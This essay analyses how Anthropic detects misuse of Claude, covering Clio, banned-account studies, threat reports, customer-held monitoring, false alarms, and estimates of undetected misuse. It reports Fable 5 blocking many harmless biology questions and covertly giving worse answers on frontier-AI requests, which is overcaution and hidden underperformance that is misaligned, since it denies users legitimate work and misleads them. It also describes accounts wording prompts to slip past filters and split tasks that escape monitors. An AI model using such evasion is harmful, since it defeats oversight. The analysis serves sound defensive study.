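Some misuse becomes visible only when someone compares conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool for finding patterns in how people use Claude, and reports that the tool has detected coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. onut (2024), in *Clio*, quotes a report of one case from the newsletter Platformer. A group of accounts was asking Claude for text to improve websites' search rankings, which is ordinary work. The prompts were carefully worded, apparently to avoid Anthropic's normal filters, but Clio identified the accounts as a network.

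The kind of anomaly signal that succeeded here did poorly in some controlled tests. Spam requires a high volume of messages, which leaves a pattern, whereas the split programming tasks of Sun, Zhao and colleagues needed only a few requests each, from identities that nobody could link.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had together identified these accounts. High-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how they organised the work, and no longer in technical skill. In response, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover patterns of behaviour typical of high-risk accounts.

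Records from live use thus become training material, which is an advantage over synthetic prompts. But the 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic's existing methods found, and none that evaded them. A detector trained on these accounts will therefore get better at finding similar ones.

The September 2026 threat report covers larger operations. CyberScoop lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic assigns the actors behind such operations internal designators so that investigators can follow an actor rather than a single conversation. Anthropic's cases also include a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Programming a dating app is ordinary work, so the fraud lies in the context around the code.

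Anthropic argues that AI is more dangerous for speeding up every stage of an attack and letting attackers reach more targets than for inventing new exploits. If so, much of the evidence will be in long sequences of fairly ordinary requests. According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's report, AI has also removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The sophistication of a request is therefore now a poorer guide to who is making it.

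These case studies show that Anthropic can find real campaigns, including some by capable attackers. They are much weaker evidence of how often it finds them, because they are a selection of notable cases and don't give the total number of campaigns, detected or not. Some of the cases involved breaches, which suggests that detection may also come after the damage.

### Detection when the customer keeps the data

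Conversations can be compared only if someone stores them. Many businesses insist on *zero data retention*, under which the AI company doesn't store their conversations, and this rules out most detection over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains the compromise behind the business service mentioned earlier, in which the customer stores the conversations and Anthropic runs its detection on them. Anthropic announced the service on 1 September, and Kovacs reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta.

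One reason to monitor for unusual behaviour is that customers' login credentials can be stolen. Someone who steals a bank's access to Claude uses a trusted account, and Anthropic says that such thefts are hard to detect without this monitoring. Anomaly detection suits this case because a company's staff use a model in fairly regular ways, so a thief is likely to stand out. If an employee departs from routine for an honest reason, the only consequence is that someone asks them about it.

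Each customer's own staff review the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's employees take no part in the review. Many customers restrict who may see legal or medical material, and their staff already have the necessary clearance. More than 100 customers helped design the service, though Help Net Security notes that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

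The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim, but looks weaker where the customer, or the employee who reads the flags, is responsible for the misuse. Keeping each company's conversations in a separate cloud may also make it harder to notice one attacker working through several companies. Until the new service was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. During those months, Anthropic could check their requests as they arrived but had no stored conversations to compare.

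### Whether the detectors are too suspicious

The most common complaint about misuse training is that it makes AI systems suspicious of honest people. Fable 5 produced many examples of this. The day after its launch, a user of Understanding AI was moved to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?", although the same question received a normal answer later that week. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says that Anthropic's refusals and classifier flags have long tended to raise false alarms.

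In an outside test, Fable 5's detectors blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects (36%), but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, and the rates may have changed soon afterwards because Anthropic can adjust the detectors at any time.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that the suspicion came from the detectors around Fable, not from safety training shared by all Claude models. This is easier to correct because Anthropic can retrain a detector or adjust its threshold without changing the model itself.

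The detectors blocked every question in high-school biology but only 73% of those in virology, which is closer to the dangerous material. Anthropic's safety margin explains some of the blocks, but a detector that ranked requests correctly and was merely strict would have blocked a larger share of the virology questions. The detectors were therefore partly failing to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which a different threshold would not fix.

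A low overall flag rate doesn't rule out a serious false-alarm problem, because the false alarms fall on a few people. Suppose 1 exchange in 1,000 concerns biology, and a detector blocks 40% of those and nothing else. Its overall flag rate is only 0.04%, but biology students would find the assistant close to useless.

#### Silent downgrades

Users objected most strongly to a hidden measure. Fable's system card disclosed that the model would give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and that this "will not be visible to the user". After an outcry, Anthropic changed the policy within about a day and now openly moves such users to Opus 4.8.

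A silent detector denies attackers useful feedback, but it also hides mistakes from honest users. Anthropic learns about false alarms partly from people who complain after a visible block, and it would lose that source of correction if the detector were silent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the boundary between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry, so mistakes were to be expected.

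On balance, the complaint is well founded for biology on Fable 5 in June but weaker as a general charge. Anthropic's later decisions support both conclusions. It removed most of the biology blocks within about two months, and it did not need to retrain Fable to do so.

### Misuse that leaves no record

Figures from live use include only the misuse that someone noticed. Anthropic says that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in its September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The record would look the same under several explanations. Fable's detectors may have stopped or discouraged attackers, or attackers may have preferred less guarded models. They may also have had too little time, since Fable had been public for under three months when the reporting period ended, or some may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

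Records can also be incomplete simply because logging was not switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that neither blocking nor logging of biology flags was switched on for conversations by Anthropic's contractors. A later scan, possible only because the transcripts still existed, marked 1,197 of them as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Until that scan, the lack of flags made it look as if there had been no risky conversations.

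Developers can estimate what they miss by comparing two detectors, much as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and releasing some fish and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds n₁ real cases, another finds n₂, and m cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one detector finds 100 cases, the other finds 80, and both find 60 of the same cases, then the total number of cases, N, is about 133. The detectors found 120 different cases between them, so about 13 were missed by both.

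The formula assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. If the same disguise gets past both detectors, the overlap is too large and the estimate of missed cases is too small. This is likely when the detectors are trained on similar data, or when one is a model assessing its own conversations and the other is a classifier built from a related model. Split tasks could escape every detector that reads only the text, in which case comparing such detectors would not reveal them.
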